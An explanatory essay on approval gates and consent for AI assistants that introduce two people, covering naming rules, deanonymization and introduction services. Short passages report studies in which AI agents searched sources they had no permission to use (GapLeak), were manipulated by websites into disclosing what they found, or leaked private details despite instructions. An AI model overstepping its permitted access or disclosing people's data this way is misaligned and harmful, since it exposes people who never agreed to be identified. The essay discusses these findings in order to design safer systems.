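# Approval gates for AI assistants that act in several steps, with the introduction of two people as the main example

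## What an approval gate is, and why an introduction needs several

An approval gate is a point at which software holds an action until it has recorded a required approval. These gates matter for AI assistants because assistants now send email, book meetings and change records for their users. Many of these jobs take several steps, and some steps affect people who never asked the assistant for anything. A single approval from the user at the start would have to cover messages not yet drafted and people not yet consulted.

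Introducing two people is a small, familiar job of this sort. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to introduce Bob, an engineer she used to work with, to Carol, who runs a small company. Bob and Carol do not know each other, and neither has asked to meet anyone. The assistant has to write to Bob and Carol separately and, if both are willing, to the two of them together.

### How an assistant acts, and where software can hold it

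The language model inside an assistant produces text and cannot send an email. The developer gives it a list of tools, and when one would help, the model produces a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". For the message to Bob, the model would produce the name of an email tool, the recipient, the subject and the text. The developer's application would then send the message and return a result, such as a confirmation that it was sent. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

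The gate sits between the request and its execution. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes one way to build it. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and returns the pending call and a saved state of the whole task. The application approves or rejects the call, and the task resumes where it stopped. The developer can store the state in the meantime, which suits introductions because Bob may take three days to answer an email.

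A program can pause for approval, however, without a person making the decision. OpenAI's sample program, which cancels a customer's order, prints a notice that the call requires approval and then approves it in the next line of code without asking anyone. The sample is only a demonstration, and a working product would ask a person at that point, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a gate that lets every call through.

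The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the user what a call contains before passing it on. Both points are recommendations ("SHOULD") rather than requirements ("MUST"), and developers design any confirmation screen themselves. Some calls are hard for a developer to hold for approval. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and these have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives anything. An email tool normally runs in the developer's own code, where a gate is practical.

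### Whose yes each message needs

User approval is Alice's yes to an action the assistant proposes. Consent is a yes from a person the action affects, here Bob or Carol, to a stated disclosure or contact. Alice decides whether the match is good and whether the wording is fit to send in her name. Bob decides whether Carol may learn who he is and write to him. Much of this depends on naming, which here means giving a recipient any detail that identifies a person, such as a job title that only one person holds.

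The first two messages are consent requests: each asks one person to agree, and goes out before any introduction.

| Message | Who reads it | Whose user approval | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent request to Bob | Bob | Alice | Nobody's, provided it does not name Carol |
| Consent request to Carol | Carol | Alice | Nobody's, provided it does not name Bob |
| Joint message | Bob and Carol | Alice | Bob and Carol |

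The introduction therefore has three gates and needs five approvals, including one from each of three people for the joint message. Bob and Carol receive the consent requests without having agreed to them beforehand, but someone has to write first. Alice already knows them both, so a carefully worded request doesn't reveal either person's identity to the other.

Alice's approval cannot replace Bob's, however well she knows him. Suppose Bob has started looking for a new job and has told Alice but nobody at work. Carol is hiring. Alice reads the assistant's draft of the joint message, finds it accurate and approves it. She does not know that Carol's business partner is married to Bob's manager, and by the evening the manager has heard that Bob wants to leave. Alice checked everything she could, but only Bob, who is harmed by the mistake, knew about the marriage and so had reason to stop the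 message.

In *Why I Won't Promise You an Intro*, the investor Neumann reaches the same position from the introducer's side. He never promises anyone an introduction, however much he may want to help, because the other person must be free to decline for any reason, valid or not. Alice must also give her approval, even if Bob is enthusiastic, because she may have had second thoughts about the match or find that the draft overstates how well she knows Carol.

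The usual confirmation prompt covers only part of this. The Model Context Protocol describes prompts to the user, here Alice. OpenAI's pause can wait for anyone's decision, but the developer still has to build the code that writes to Bob, receives his answer and matches it to the right pending call.

### The double opt-in introduction by hand

People who make many introductions already have a routine for getting both people's consent. They call it a double opt-in introduction, which the introducer makes only after each person has separately agreed to it. People usually trace the practice to *The Double Opt-In Introduction* (2009), a short blog post in which Fred Wilson proposed it for anyone introducing two strangers. Wilson, a New York venture capitalist, was sending half a dozen or more introductions a day and sometimes receiving dozens.

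His reasons were awkwardness and time. Some of his friends ignored introductions they did not want, while others promised to get back in a month and never did. Wilson disliked both habits, but he also disliked writing an outright refusal, so he often took meetings he did not want. That left him less time for the people he did want to meet.

The courtesy was older than the post. Several readers replied that they had always asked first, and one said people had done the same before email. Another, J.D. Falk, pointed out that "double opt-in" came from email marketing, where one subscriber signs up and then confirms. In an introduction, two people each agree once. Wilson's version still caught on among investors. Neumann calls its use in Silicon Valley today "near-religious" and counts skipping it among the worst breaches of etiquette an introducer can commit there.

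CSS-Tricks, a website for web developers, set out the steps eight years after Wilson's post. The introducer writes two separate emails, one to each person. In each email, the introducer endorses the other person, describes them using only relevant details that do not identify them, and makes it easy for the reader to say no or not answer. If both reply that they are interested, the introducer sends a third email that names them to each other, and then leaves the conversation.

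This way, a refusal embarrasses nobody, because Bob turns down an unnamed founder and Carol never finds out who declined. If Carol had asked Alice for Bob by name, though, she would know who had declined. When a reader raised this case, Wilson replied that he tells the asker the truth, and he told another reader that delivering such news is part of a middleman's job. He also agreed that asking only one side can be enough when the other side requested the introduction. Neither Bob nor Carol requested this one, so Alice still has to ask both.

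CSS-Tricks adds safety, a reason that Wilson's post does not mention. An introducer should share someone's contact details only with that person's permission. An ordinary joint email breaks this rule because each recipient can see the other's address.

Some of Wilson's readers criticized the routine. One counted at least three emails for every introduction, and more when somebody declines. Wilson answered that he knew all about the headaches. Another reader, Jared Goralnick, would write to both people at once whenever the benefit to each was beyond doubt. Wilson thought it hard to know whether another person really wants an introduction, and added, "I never assume that they do". An assistant has more reason to be cautious than Wilson did, since it may have only a few old emails and Alice's opinion to go on.

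The blogger swissmiss (2012) wrote that she felt guilty about six unanswered surprise introductions in her inbox. One commenter raised a different objection, that a friendly refusal takes thirty seconds to write. This is a fair answer to her guilt, but it does not address disclosure, because a polite refusal does not remove Bob's address from Carol's mailbox.

This is etiquette, and nobody in these exchanges measured whether asking first works better. The closest thing to a measurement is from Steven Kane, another of Wilson's readers, who always asked both sides and said 100 per cent of his introductions succeeded. The case for double opt-in rests more on the argument about disclosure than on evidence like this.

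### Why disclosure is a hard case

When Alice follows the routine by hand, she reads Bob's reply and decides whether to write the third email. An assistant takes over both the reading and the writing, and a mistake in either can reveal a name.

In some kinds of work, the user can repair such mistakes afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, and the user can press Escape twice to go back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that this covers only changes to files. The program cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases, so users control those beforehand through permissions. Sending an email is also a remote action, because the message ends up in someone else's mailbox.

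Disclosure is harder to repair than many remote actions. An administrator can often restore a damaged database from a backup, and a shop can refund a mistaken charge, but no later message can make Carol forget Bob's name once she has read it. Some mail programs wait a few seconds before sending so that the writer can cancel, but this only helps if the writer spots the error in that time. The error is also easy to miss. A bad edit to a program will often make a test fail, but the model receives the same confirmation for a joint message whether or not Bob consented to being named.

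Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what AI agents (assistants that act through tools) do at present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from developers' use of the company's models. About 0.8 per cent of them, or some 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made both classifications, seeing each call in isolation. The 73 per cent refers to all calls, so it does not establish that a human was involved in the irreversible ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. For an assistant that works mostly in someone's mailbox, the share of irreversible actions would presumably be much higher.

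Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also asks organisations that use AI agents to define checkpoints at which a human must approve, and gives high-stakes or irreversible actions as examples. The guidance is part of a government framework that the minister Josephine Teo announced on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The joint message needs a checkpoint by that standard. It is a separate question whether Alice's approval is enough or Bob and Carol must answer too.

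Wrongly releasing a message also does more harm than wrongly holding one. If the software holds the joint message after Bob has agreed, the introduction arrives late, but if it releases the message without his agreement, Carol learns who he is and the disclosure can't be undone. A gate on disclosures should therefore stay closed when the evidence of consent is missing or unclear, much as CSS-Tricks lets a person decline by not answering.

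The model may write "Bob is happy to meet Carol" based on an email from Bob, a hopeful guess by Alice, or a misreading of a reply about something else. The wording would be the same in each case, so the sentence isn't evidence that Bob agreed. The evidence is the source record, which is the person's own reply as the mail or messaging system holds it, with sender, time and exact words. Software uses the source record to make the consent record, a structured entry that shows who agreed to what, when they agreed and when the consent expires.

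Suppose Bob writes that he would be glad to talk to the founder Alice described, but not before June. His email is the source record. A consent record that reads only "Bob: yes" omits his condition. Software that checks the consent record against the email before releasing the joint message might catch the omission.

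## An introduction protocol for software agents, and how to keep names out of it

Alice's assistant needs a fixed order for its messages and a way to tell, at any point, which one it may send next. *Aries RFC 0028* (Hardman, Curren and colleagues, 2019) sets out such an order for software agents that act on people's behalf. Aries is a family of open specifications for digital identities that people control themselves, and an RFC, or request for comments, is a document that presents a design for discussion. The example in the RFC also uses the names Alice, Bob and Carol.

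### How the Introduce Protocol works

In this protocol, Alice is the introducer, and Bob and Carol are the introducees. Alice's software has to gather consent and contact information from both introducees and then invite them to connect. They decide what to do with the invitation, and the introduction counts as complete either way.

Each participant's software moves through a series of states that track the introduction's progress. Alice's software starts in "arranging", where it sends proposals to the introducees and collects their answers. In "delivering", it forwards one introducee's contact invitation to the other. In the optional "confirming" state, it tells an introducee that it has forwarded the invitation. It then reaches "done". Bob's software is "deciding" until he answers the proposal, "waiting" until the introduction comes through, and then "done".

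A proposal asks for approval and describes the other person in a field called "to". The response has a field called "approve", which is true if the sender agrees, and usually includes an invitation with a technical address that others can use to connect to the sender. An introducee who cannot or does not want to share an address may leave out the invitation, but at least one of the two must include one because Alice's last step is to forward it. If Bob includes an invitation and Carol does not, Alice's software passes Bob's to Carol, and Carol's software uses it to contact him. Bob can also send Alice a separate message, called a request, to ask for an introduction to Carol, and Alice may refuse or take her time.

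The RFC's own page gives its status as "proposed" and "not yet implemented", and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Aries RFCs by Status* still lists it among the proposals. "Not yet implemented" is not quite right, because *introduce* (2023), an entry in pkg.go.dev, the public index of software for the Go programming language, documents a package that implements the protocol's messages. The latest version of the module no longer contains that package, so it makes sense to read the protocol as a detailed design that is not in wide use.

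Hardman and colleagues leave several questions open. A proposal can include an expiry time, but they have not specified what happens when it passes. Their section on errors is only a placeholder. They have not settled whether a response needs a digital signature, how an introducee would ask for confirmation, or whether Alice may pass a public body's published invitation to a private person. Alice would run into the missing timeout rules first, since people often leave proposals unanswered.

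### A name before an answer

In the basic proposal, the "to" field contains only a name. Carol's proposal therefore contains Bob's name, and it may reach her before Bob has answered his own proposal or even seen it. If Bob then refuses, Carol does not receive his invitation or contact details, but she already knows who he is and can probably find his address in a minute. Bob is looking for a job in secret, so he is harmed as soon as Carol reads the proposal.

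A fuller version of the proposal can add a description, a location and a picture. It can include a field called "proposed", which shows whether the other person has also received a proposal. Even if the other person's name is left out, Carol learns from this field whether Alice has already approached them.

The messaging app Briar has a comparable feature. According to Briar's *Introduction Client*, the request to each introducee carries the other's nickname and public key, a long code that stays with that person's account. If one of them declines, the introducer's app forwards the refusal to the other. This is reasonable for an app designed mainly to let two people exchange keys safely, but it would suit Bob badly because Carol would learn who he is and that he turned her down.

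Neither problem comes from the idea of a go-between, and the Aries protocol needs only a small fix. The name is an optional field in the Go package, so software could leave it empty and fill in only a description. But the protocol has no rule about when a name may appear.

### The naming rule and the messages it allows

Nothing that identifies X goes to Y unless X's consent to be identified to Y is on record. This rule applies in both directions, so an introduction needs two such consents.

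Adoption law sets a similar limit. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Release of identifying information; confidential intermediary services* protects names, addresses and "other information that reasonably could be expected to lead directly to the identity" of adoptees and their birth parents. An agency may act as a go-between with the written consent of everyone involved, and it must make contact in a way that prevents incidental disclosure. For Bob, this would mean writing to his private address, since his employer may be able to read his work mail.

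Neither Bob nor Carol asked for this introduction, so the simplest arrangement treats them alike. Each decides from a description of the other, and they learn each other's names together at the end.

| Message | What it may contain | What must be on record first | What each person knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent request to Bob | A description of Carol that does not identify her; what she would learn about Bob if he agrees; a reply-by date | Alice's approval of the exact text | Bob knows that Alice has a founder in mind for him. Carol knows nothing. |
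| Consent request to Carol | A description of Bob that does not identify him; what he would learn about Carol if she agrees; the same reply-by date | Alice's approval of the exact text | Carol knows that Alice has an engineer in mind for her. Bob knows nothing new. |
| Joint message | Both names, both addresses and whatever else each agreed to share | Bob's consent to be identified to Carol; Carol's consent to be identified to Bob; Alice's approval of the exact text | Each knows who the other is and that the other agreed. |
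| Closing note to a person who agreed, if the introduction fails | That the introduction is not going ahead, with no name and no reason | A reply-by date that has passed without both consents, or a change of mind by Alice; Alice's approval of the wording | The reader knows that no introduction will follow. The other person learns nothing. |

Bob agrees to be identified to someone whose name he does not know. The consent record must therefore contain the exact description he read and an internal reference to Carol, which he never sees. If Alice later decides that Dan's company would suit Bob better, Bob's consent does not extend to Dan, even if the same description fits both Carol and Dan.

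Deciding from a description without names protects both people if the introduction fails, but it leaves them poorly informed. Only Bob knows that Carol's business partner is married to his manager, and he can't see the danger in a request that mentions only "a founder who is building a payments company". He may well say yes, and his manager will then hear about the introduction even though Bob's consent was properly recorded.

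The assistant can reduce this risk by asking Bob, in the same message, whether he needs to avoid any company or person. If he names the business that his manager's husband part-owns, software can compare his answer with Carol's details and stop the introduction. This works only if Bob thinks to mention the business. It also leaks a little information, because if Bob excludes a company and then hears that the introduction is off, he may guess that the founder was at that company.

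### Naming the person who asked

Suppose instead that Carol had asked Alice whether she knew a good payments engineer. Carol wants the introduction, so it is reasonable to name her first. In Feng's *The double opt-in intro*, a guide from the software company Happenstance, the person who wants the introduction supplies a paragraph for the introducer to forward, and the other person reads it before deciding. The naming rule still applies, and only the order of the records changes.

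| Message | What it may contain | What must be on record first | What each person knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent request to Carol | That Alice has one person in mind; what this person would learn about Carol | Carol's own request; Alice's approval of the exact text | Carol knows that Alice has someone in mind. Bob knows nothing. |
| Consent request to Bob | Carol's name, her company and what she is looking for | Carol's consent to be identified to Bob; Alice's approval of the exact text | Bob knows who Carol is and what she wants. Carol knows nothing new. |
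| Joint message | Both names, both addresses and whatever else each agreed to share | Both consents; Alice's approval of the exact text | Each knows who the other is and that the other agreed. |
| Closing note to Carol, if the introduction fails | That the introduction is not going ahead, with no name and no reason | A reply-by date that has passed without Bob's consent, or a change of mind by Alice; Alice's approval of the wording | Carol knows that no introduction will follow. Bob still knows who she is. |

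Bob benefits greatly from this order because he can look Carol up, see her business partner's name and decline without her ever finding out whom Alice asked. He also does not have to guess whether a vague description hides a job worth having.

Carol loses some privacy this way, because Bob learns that she is hiring and for what role, and he still knows this if he declines. If Alice then asks four more engineers, five people know about Carol's plans, and Carol may not have met any of them. The consent record should include how many people Carol has agreed to be named to, and a forwardable paragraph should count as consent only for the people she wrote it for.

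Being named does Carol little harm if she has already advertised the job, but a lot if her plans are secret. Bob could lose his present job if he is named to the wrong person. When the stakes are this uneven, the assistant can use the second order even though nobody asked for the introduction. In its request to Carol, it would also ask whether Alice may name her to the engineer before he decides. If Carol says no, she and Bob still have the descriptions.

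### When a description names someone

Both orders rely on describing a person without identifying them. This is harder than it looks, because whether a description identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows.

Take the request that describes Bob to Carol. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The assistant writes that Alice has in mind "an engineer I used to work with, who builds payment systems, lives in Lisbon and has led a team". Carol knows where Alice used to work, and a professional networking site shows her forty engineers who were there at the same time. Twelve of the forty build payment systems. Three of those twelve live in Lisbon, and only one of the three has led a team. The arithmetic is

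40 × 12/40 × 3/12 × 1/3 = 1,

so Carol has Bob's name without any message having contained it.

The details identified the person only in combination. Suppose nine of the forty live in Lisbon and eight have led a team. Any one of the three details would then have left Carol with at least eight candidates, and software that checked the details one at a time would have passed them all. The software has to count the people who match all the details together, including those given to the same reader in earlier messages. If the assistant leaves out the city at first and supplies it when Carol asks, she still ends up with only one candidate.

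This count is convenient to keep in bits, the unit of information theory. One bit halves the list of candidates, so picking one person out of forty takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. A detail that leaves a fraction p of the candidates reveals −log₂ p bits. Here the payments work reveals 1.7 bits, Lisbon another 2.0 and the team 1.6, for a total of 5.3. Software could keep a running total for each reader and stop well short of 5.3 bits.

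The assistant can make the description safer by dropping the city and the team, which leaves twelve candidates, or by replacing Lisbon with "southern Europe". Each cut makes Carol's decision a little worse. A developer might require at least ten remaining candidates, but any minimum is a matter of judgment, and the candidates are rarely equally likely. If Carol notices that one of the twelve has just updated his online profile, she can make a good guess.

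The bigger difficulty is that the assistant does not know what list Carol will start from. She might have no idea where Alice worked, or she might give the description to her own AI agent. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well such an agent can identify people. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed names, account handles and personal links, and asked an agent with web search who each person was. It correctly identified 226 of them, and about 90 per cent of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

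That result overstates the danger to Bob. The users had openly linked their real identities to their accounts, and Lermen and colleagues note that such people are much easier to identify than most people who use a pseudonym. A profile drawn from someone's posts also contains far more information than two sentences from Alice.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) is a closer comparison. It examines interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 125 interviews, 24 mentioned published work, and Li's method found the exact publication for six of those from the descriptions of the research. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents. A distinctive project points to a small group of people, and sometimes to one, which is why "She built the fraud detection for a Portuguese bank's first mobile app" is a bad description.

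Alice's software can turn this into a test. Before sending the request, it gives a separate model with web search the description and whatever is public about Alice, then asks for Bob's name. The description fails if the model finds him, but not finding him is weaker evidence because Carol may know things that are not on the web. The model may also refuse to try, which the software should not count as a pass. When Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the same 125 interviews, it refused or offered no name in 22 cases.

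The *InferPriv* benchmark (2026) measures whether an outsider can work out private facts about the user from cues in an assistant's messages. It was built because earlier tests mostly looked for facts stated outright, which can greatly understate the risk. For example, "He could start as soon as his notice period allows" does not mention a job search, but Carol will infer one from it.

### Keeping the name from the drafter

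There is little evidence that a developer can rely on instructing the model not to reveal names. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B twenty everyday tasks, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Between 81 and 88 per cent of the tool calls contained private information that the task did not need. When the instructions told the models to keep such information to a minimum, and gave examples, 36 to 76 per cent of the calls still contained it. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

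In a more recent proof of concept, however, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) had Gemini send emails, and 71 per cent of the personal details tracked in Gemini's memory reached an outside recipient at least once. The conversations themselves had not supplied those details. Only 10 per cent of direct identifiers leaked, but exposing other kinds of personal detail can make an introduction go wrong, as the case of the forty engineers shows.

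*AgentSocialBench* (2026), which tests agents that mediate between people, reports that instructions for describing sensitive information in general terms led agents to discuss it more. Describing Bob without naming him is this kind of task.

A drafter cannot leak a name it never received. *AirGapAgent* (2024) applies this idea to assistants that talk to outsiders. One component has access to all of the user's data and selects the minimum needed for the task. A second component holds the conversation and receives only that selection, so an outsider who tricks it into revealing everything it has still cannot get the rest of the data. An introduction could follow these steps.

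1. Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, reads the consent records and works out which message is due.
2. The code assembles the material for the draft: the reader's first name, the tested description of the other person, what a yes would disclose, and the reply-by date. In a request to Bob, Carol appears only as "the founder".
3. The drafting model writes the message from this material alone.
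4. A separate checker, which does have the names, examines the complete message.
5. Alice approves the exact message, and the code sends it.

The model can also draft the joint message with placeholders. The code inserts the names and addresses only after it has found both consents and confirmed that neither has expired. Alice sees the finished text before it goes out.

Step 3 works only if the drafting model has no other way to get the name. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web agents built on three frameworks and six models. When the agents lacked information that a task seemed to need, they searched sources they had no permission to use, and manipulated websites could get them to disclose what they found. A drafting model that has only "the founder" to work with may well look for the name if it can search Alice's mailbox. It therefore needs to run without access to a mailbox, contacts, web search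 or memory of earlier conversations. In the GapLeak tests, limiting access reduced disclosure, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. This should be less of a problem for a two-paragraph email, because the code has already supplied everything the email needs.

Whoever writes the description still has to know who Bob is. AirGapAgent uses a language model to select the information to share, which could let an identifying detail through. Alice could write the description herself, but she may not realise that Bob is the only team leader in Lisbon. Bob is more likely to know. The assistant can therefore include its proposed description in Bob's consent request, and send Carol's request only after he approves the wording. This delays the introduction by however long Bob takes to reply, but it lets the person with the most to lose check the description before anyone else reads it.

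### Checking everything around the text

Even if the text of a draft leaves out a person's name, other parts of the message can include it. "Intro: Bob / Carol" is a natural subject line, and the software may generate it separately from the text. Copying Carol on the request to Bob shows each of them the other's address. If the assistant replies in an old thread, the earlier emails below the reply may include Carol's signature. An attached CV often has its owner's name in the file name and in the file's hidden properties. A link to a profile page usually contains the person's name, and a shared document may display its owner.

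Calendar invitations need special care because they can reveal names too early. An assistant might reserve a time for the call before both people have agreed, and put their names in the title and their addresses on the guest list. Li and Xu saw a similar failure when they asked three models for a calendar entry for couples counselling. All three put the therapist's full name and the nature of the appointment in the title, where "Appointment" would have been enough.

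Forbidding most of these things is easier than searching them for names. Until both consents are on record, each message can be a new plain-text email to one recipient, with a fixed subject line and no attachments, links or calendar entries. ResearchMatch, a registry that connects volunteers with medical studies in the United States, has similar rules. Rutgers' *Initial Contact Email Requirements* limits a researcher's first message to 2,000 characters and bans phone numbers, email addresses and websites. FAU's *Welcome to ResearchMatch* adds that the message may not contain the researcher's name, and that researchers must certify this before sending it.

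A certificate is only the sender's claim. An ethics board approves the wording, but according to ResearchMatch's *Volunteer Agreement*, the registry itself does not look at messages before they go out. An assistant's software can check every message before it goes out, comparing each part with a list of Carol's names, nicknames, addresses, employer and account handles, and hold the message if anything matches.

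Matching names against a list is simpler than finding private information in general. The default detector in ToolMinimize caught only about 43 per cent of direct identifiers, but it had to find them without a list, whereas the introduction software has a list of the people it must protect. List matching will still miss a misspelled name or a phrase like "the woman who won the founders' prize last year", so it cannot replace the test of the description. ToolMinimize blocks the call if a check cannot finish, which is a good default. It also marks email fields for review instead of rewriting them, which makes sense here too, because if software changed the wording after Alice approved it, Bob would read something she had not approved.

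### Refusal, silence and expiry

Suppose Bob agrees and Carol does not. Telling Bob that she declined reveals that Alice asked her, that she read the request and that she decided against it. Bob had only a description of her, but if he later meets a founder who fits it and knows Alice, he may work out who turned him down.

Wilson tells the asker the truth in such cases, and one of his readers argued that this is kinder because people who know the facts can adjust their pitch. That is a fair argument if the person who refused doesn't mind the asker knowing, but an assistant can't assume that, and it can be truthful without giving the reason. "This introduction isn't going ahead" is accurate whether Carol refused, she never replied, Alice changed her mind or Bob's exclusion ruled out the match. Another reader suggested warning people in advance that the other side does not always accept. The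 consent request can include that warning so that the closing note doesn't come as a surprise.

Neutral wording protects Carol only if the assistant uses it every time. If it writes "she's travelling until May" when that is the reason and uses the neutral sentence only after a refusal, Bob will soon learn that the neutral sentence means a refusal. The timing of the closing note can also reveal her answer. A note sent an hour after Carol replies suggests that she refused, while one sent on the reply-by date could equally mean that she never replied. The assistant should always send the note on that date. Bob then waits a few days longer for bad news, which is a drawback if he is holding other plans open.

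ResearchMatch treats refusal and silence alike. A researcher receives a volunteer's contact details if the volunteer agrees, and otherwise receives nothing about them. Silence is much more common than an explicit no. For *Usability and Acceptability of a Smartphone App to Assess Partner Communication*, a study that recruited through the registry in 2020, researchers wrote to 1,172 volunteers. Within two weeks, 104 had agreed to contact, 45 had declined and 1,023 had not responded. Only about 4 per cent of those who did not agree had explicitly declined. Alice's friends will surely answer her more often than volunteers answer a stranger, but software that waited for an explicit no would still sometimes wait indefinitely.

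If Carol hasn't replied by the reply-by date, her silence counts as a no. *Transforming research recruitment* reports that about 20 per cent of 23,700 patients answered an invitation to a study, two thirds of them within 24 hours. A one-day deadline would have missed the other third, so a week or ten days seems sensible for a personal email. The software has to keep track of the open introduction until then. One reminder is reasonable, but several would put pressure on Carol to agree and undo much of the benefit of letting her say no by not replying.

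Consent also needs an expiry date. Bob may agree in March and have a new job by June, when Carol writes back. His consent record should expire at a time stated in the request, and the software should check the date again just before it sends the joint message. If the consent has lapsed, the assistant should ask Bob again in the words of the original request, because "the founder has now agreed, are you still interested?" would reveal Carol's answer.

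Either person can withdraw until the joint message goes out, but not afterwards, and withdrawing has the same effect as refusing. ResearchMatch likewise warns its volunteers that leaving the registry does not remove their details from researchers who already have them.

### Matchmaking by cryptography

In everything so far, Alice's assistant sees both answers and is trusted to keep them to itself. Cryptographers have looked for ways to do without that trust. *Private Handshakes* (2008) traces the work to the 1980s, when Baldwin and Gramlich designed a protocol that let people with the same "wish" find each other in private. Their protocol needed a trusted third party online. Meadows soon removed that requirement, and Zhang and Needham later managed without either a third party or public-key cryptography. All of these protocols are weak when a wish is easy to guess, because anyone who enters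 the guessed wish gets matched with the people who really hold it and learns who they are.

Another limit is that cryptography cannot hide Carol's refusal from Bob if he accepts. Write b = 1 if Bob says yes and b = 0 if he says no, and define c the same way for Carol. A perfect protocol reveals only the product b × c, which is 1 when both agree and 0 otherwise. If Bob said no, the product is 0 whatever Carol answered, so he learns nothing about her interest. If he said yes, the product equals c, so he learns her answer. Alice's closing note hides a refusal slightly better, since it could equally mean that Carol never replied or that Alice had second thoughts.

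*Prime Match* (2023) uses a go-between much as an introduction does. A bank pairs two clients, neither of whom knows who the other is. Each enters a private list of securities it wants to buy or sell, and the clients and the bank learn only the matches. This guarantee holds as long as the bank follows the protocol. If the clients can communicate only through the bank and cannot check identities independently, a dishonest bank could pretend to be the other client. Alice's assistant would be in the same position between Bob and Carol. It also knows who they both are and has to learn that both agreed before it can send the joint message. For a single introduction among friends, the cryptography would therefore hide little more than which of them said no.

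## What AI introduction services disclose, and when

Several companies now offer software that does Alice's job. A user describes the sort of person they would like to meet, and the software finds a match among the people it has on file and introduces them. The companies advertise that both people must agree, and some call this "double opt-in". The difference between the services that matters most to Bob is how much each person learns about the other before answering. Almost all public information about this comes from the companies' own help pages and announcements, which describe how a product is meant to work and also help to sell it.

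### A recruiter who sees the candidate before asking

Jack & Jill is a recruitment service with two AI agents, Jack for candidates and Jill for recruiters. Its help page for recruiters, *Introductions*, describes what happens when a recruiter wants to meet a candidate.

1. The recruiter sees a suitable candidate and clicks "Request Intro".
2. Jill sends Jack a message about the role and why the candidate might fit it.
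3. Jack contacts the candidate by email or WhatsApp and presents the job in the light of what it knows about the candidate's goals.
4. The candidate tells Jack whether he is interested.
5. If he is, Jill sends an email that introduces the two. If he isn't, Jill emails the recruiter to report that he declined.

Neither side receives the other's contact information unless both agree. But the recruiter has to see a candidate before asking for him, and the help page has no rule about when his name may appear. Leaving the name out might not help much, because a detailed work history can identify him just as the description did among Alice's forty former colleagues.

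Suppose Bob signs up with Jack, and Carol recruits through Jill. Carol sees Bob's profile and tells her business partner that a good payments engineer is available. The partner mentions it to his wife, who is Bob's manager. Nobody has asked Bob about Carol yet. When he signed up, he presumably accepted that recruiters could see his profile, but he didn't know which recruiters they would be.

Carol also learns of a refusal, and the candidate then stays in an archive of people who passed. Because she clicked on one particular person, she knows who declined, however the refusal is worded. Telling her lets her stop waiting and approach someone else. Feng similarly advises people who make introductions by hand to pass on the refusal plainly, with anything useful the person said, and not to ask again on someone else's behalf. That works well when the person declining has nothing to hide, but Bob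 would rather Carol had never known there was anyone to ask.

The recruiter can edit a "pitch", a short description of the role that is the same for every candidate, and Jack then adapts it to each person. The help page doesn't mention a step in which the recruiter approves the adapted version. If Bob said he wanted remote work and Jack therefore told him the job was fully remote, Bob might agree to a job that Carol isn't offering. Alice's assistant avoids this problem by showing her the exact text of the message.

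Jill also acts on an answer that the candidate gave to Jack. One company runs both agents, so it could have software compare Jack's report with the candidate's own message before Jill sends anything. The help page does not mention such a check.

### A developer who agrees before the recruiter sees him

daily.dev's recruiting service for software developers uses the opposite order. According to daily.dev's *What is a double opt-in intro?*, as the help page stood in December 2025, the company first shows the recruiter's approved brief and screening questions to developers whom its system has matched with the role. A developer who is interested answers the questions and opts in. Only then does the recruiter receive that developer's details and answers. The recruiter confirms, and daily.dev introduces the two by email.

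Suppose, using invented figures, that the software matches 100 developers with a job. The recruiter would want to meet one in five of them, one in four would want the job, and neither preference depends on the other. Whichever side is asked first, the result is 100 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 5 introductions, but the order changes how many people are exposed.

| | Recruiter chooses first | Developer chooses first |
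|---|---|---|
| Developers the recruiter sees | 100 | 25 |
| Developers who have to consider the job | 20 | 100 |
| Developers the recruiter sees but never meets | 95 | 20 |
| Introductions | 5 | 5 |

When the recruiter chooses first, 80 of the 95 developers never hear that anyone looked at them. When the developers choose first, the 20 whom the recruiter turns down have all agreed to be seen, but they have answered screening questions for nothing, and more developers have to read about the job. Letting recruiters choose first therefore saves candidates time but gives them less privacy.

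A developer who declines at the start can also do so without the recruiter knowing, because the recruiter does not yet know about him. If he opts in and the recruiter then rejects him, the recruiter will already have read his answers. The help page does not cover what happens to him after that, except that no introduction follows.

This order nearly follows the naming rule, under which nothing that identifies Bob goes to Carol until he agrees to be identified to her. Whether it fully complies depends on whether the brief names Carol's company. If it does, Bob can look up her business partner and decline. If the brief refers only to "a growing payments firm", he consents without knowing who will read his details. The recruiter may also ask for clarification before confirming, and Bob's original yes may not cover what he or daily.dev adds in reply.

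The help page recommends the procedure to recruiters because it saves them unsolicited messages and means fewer candidates stop replying. It gives no figures on how many stop replying under either order.

### What Boardy promises

Boardy is an AI matchmaker for founders, investors and people looking for work or staff. Users talk to it by voice or message it on services such as WhatsApp, and it looks for other users who might suit them. On its homepage, *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs*, Boardy promises to "only make the intro once you both say yes". It schedules a meeting after that, which avoids an early calendar invitation that could reveal both names. In a press release, Boardy's business partner Stirlingshire Investments (2026) also calls the introductions double opt-in.

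The promise covers the introduction, but not what Boardy may tell Carol about Bob when asking whether she would like to meet him. Boardy could give her his name and employer at that point, wait for both of them to answer, and still keep the promise.

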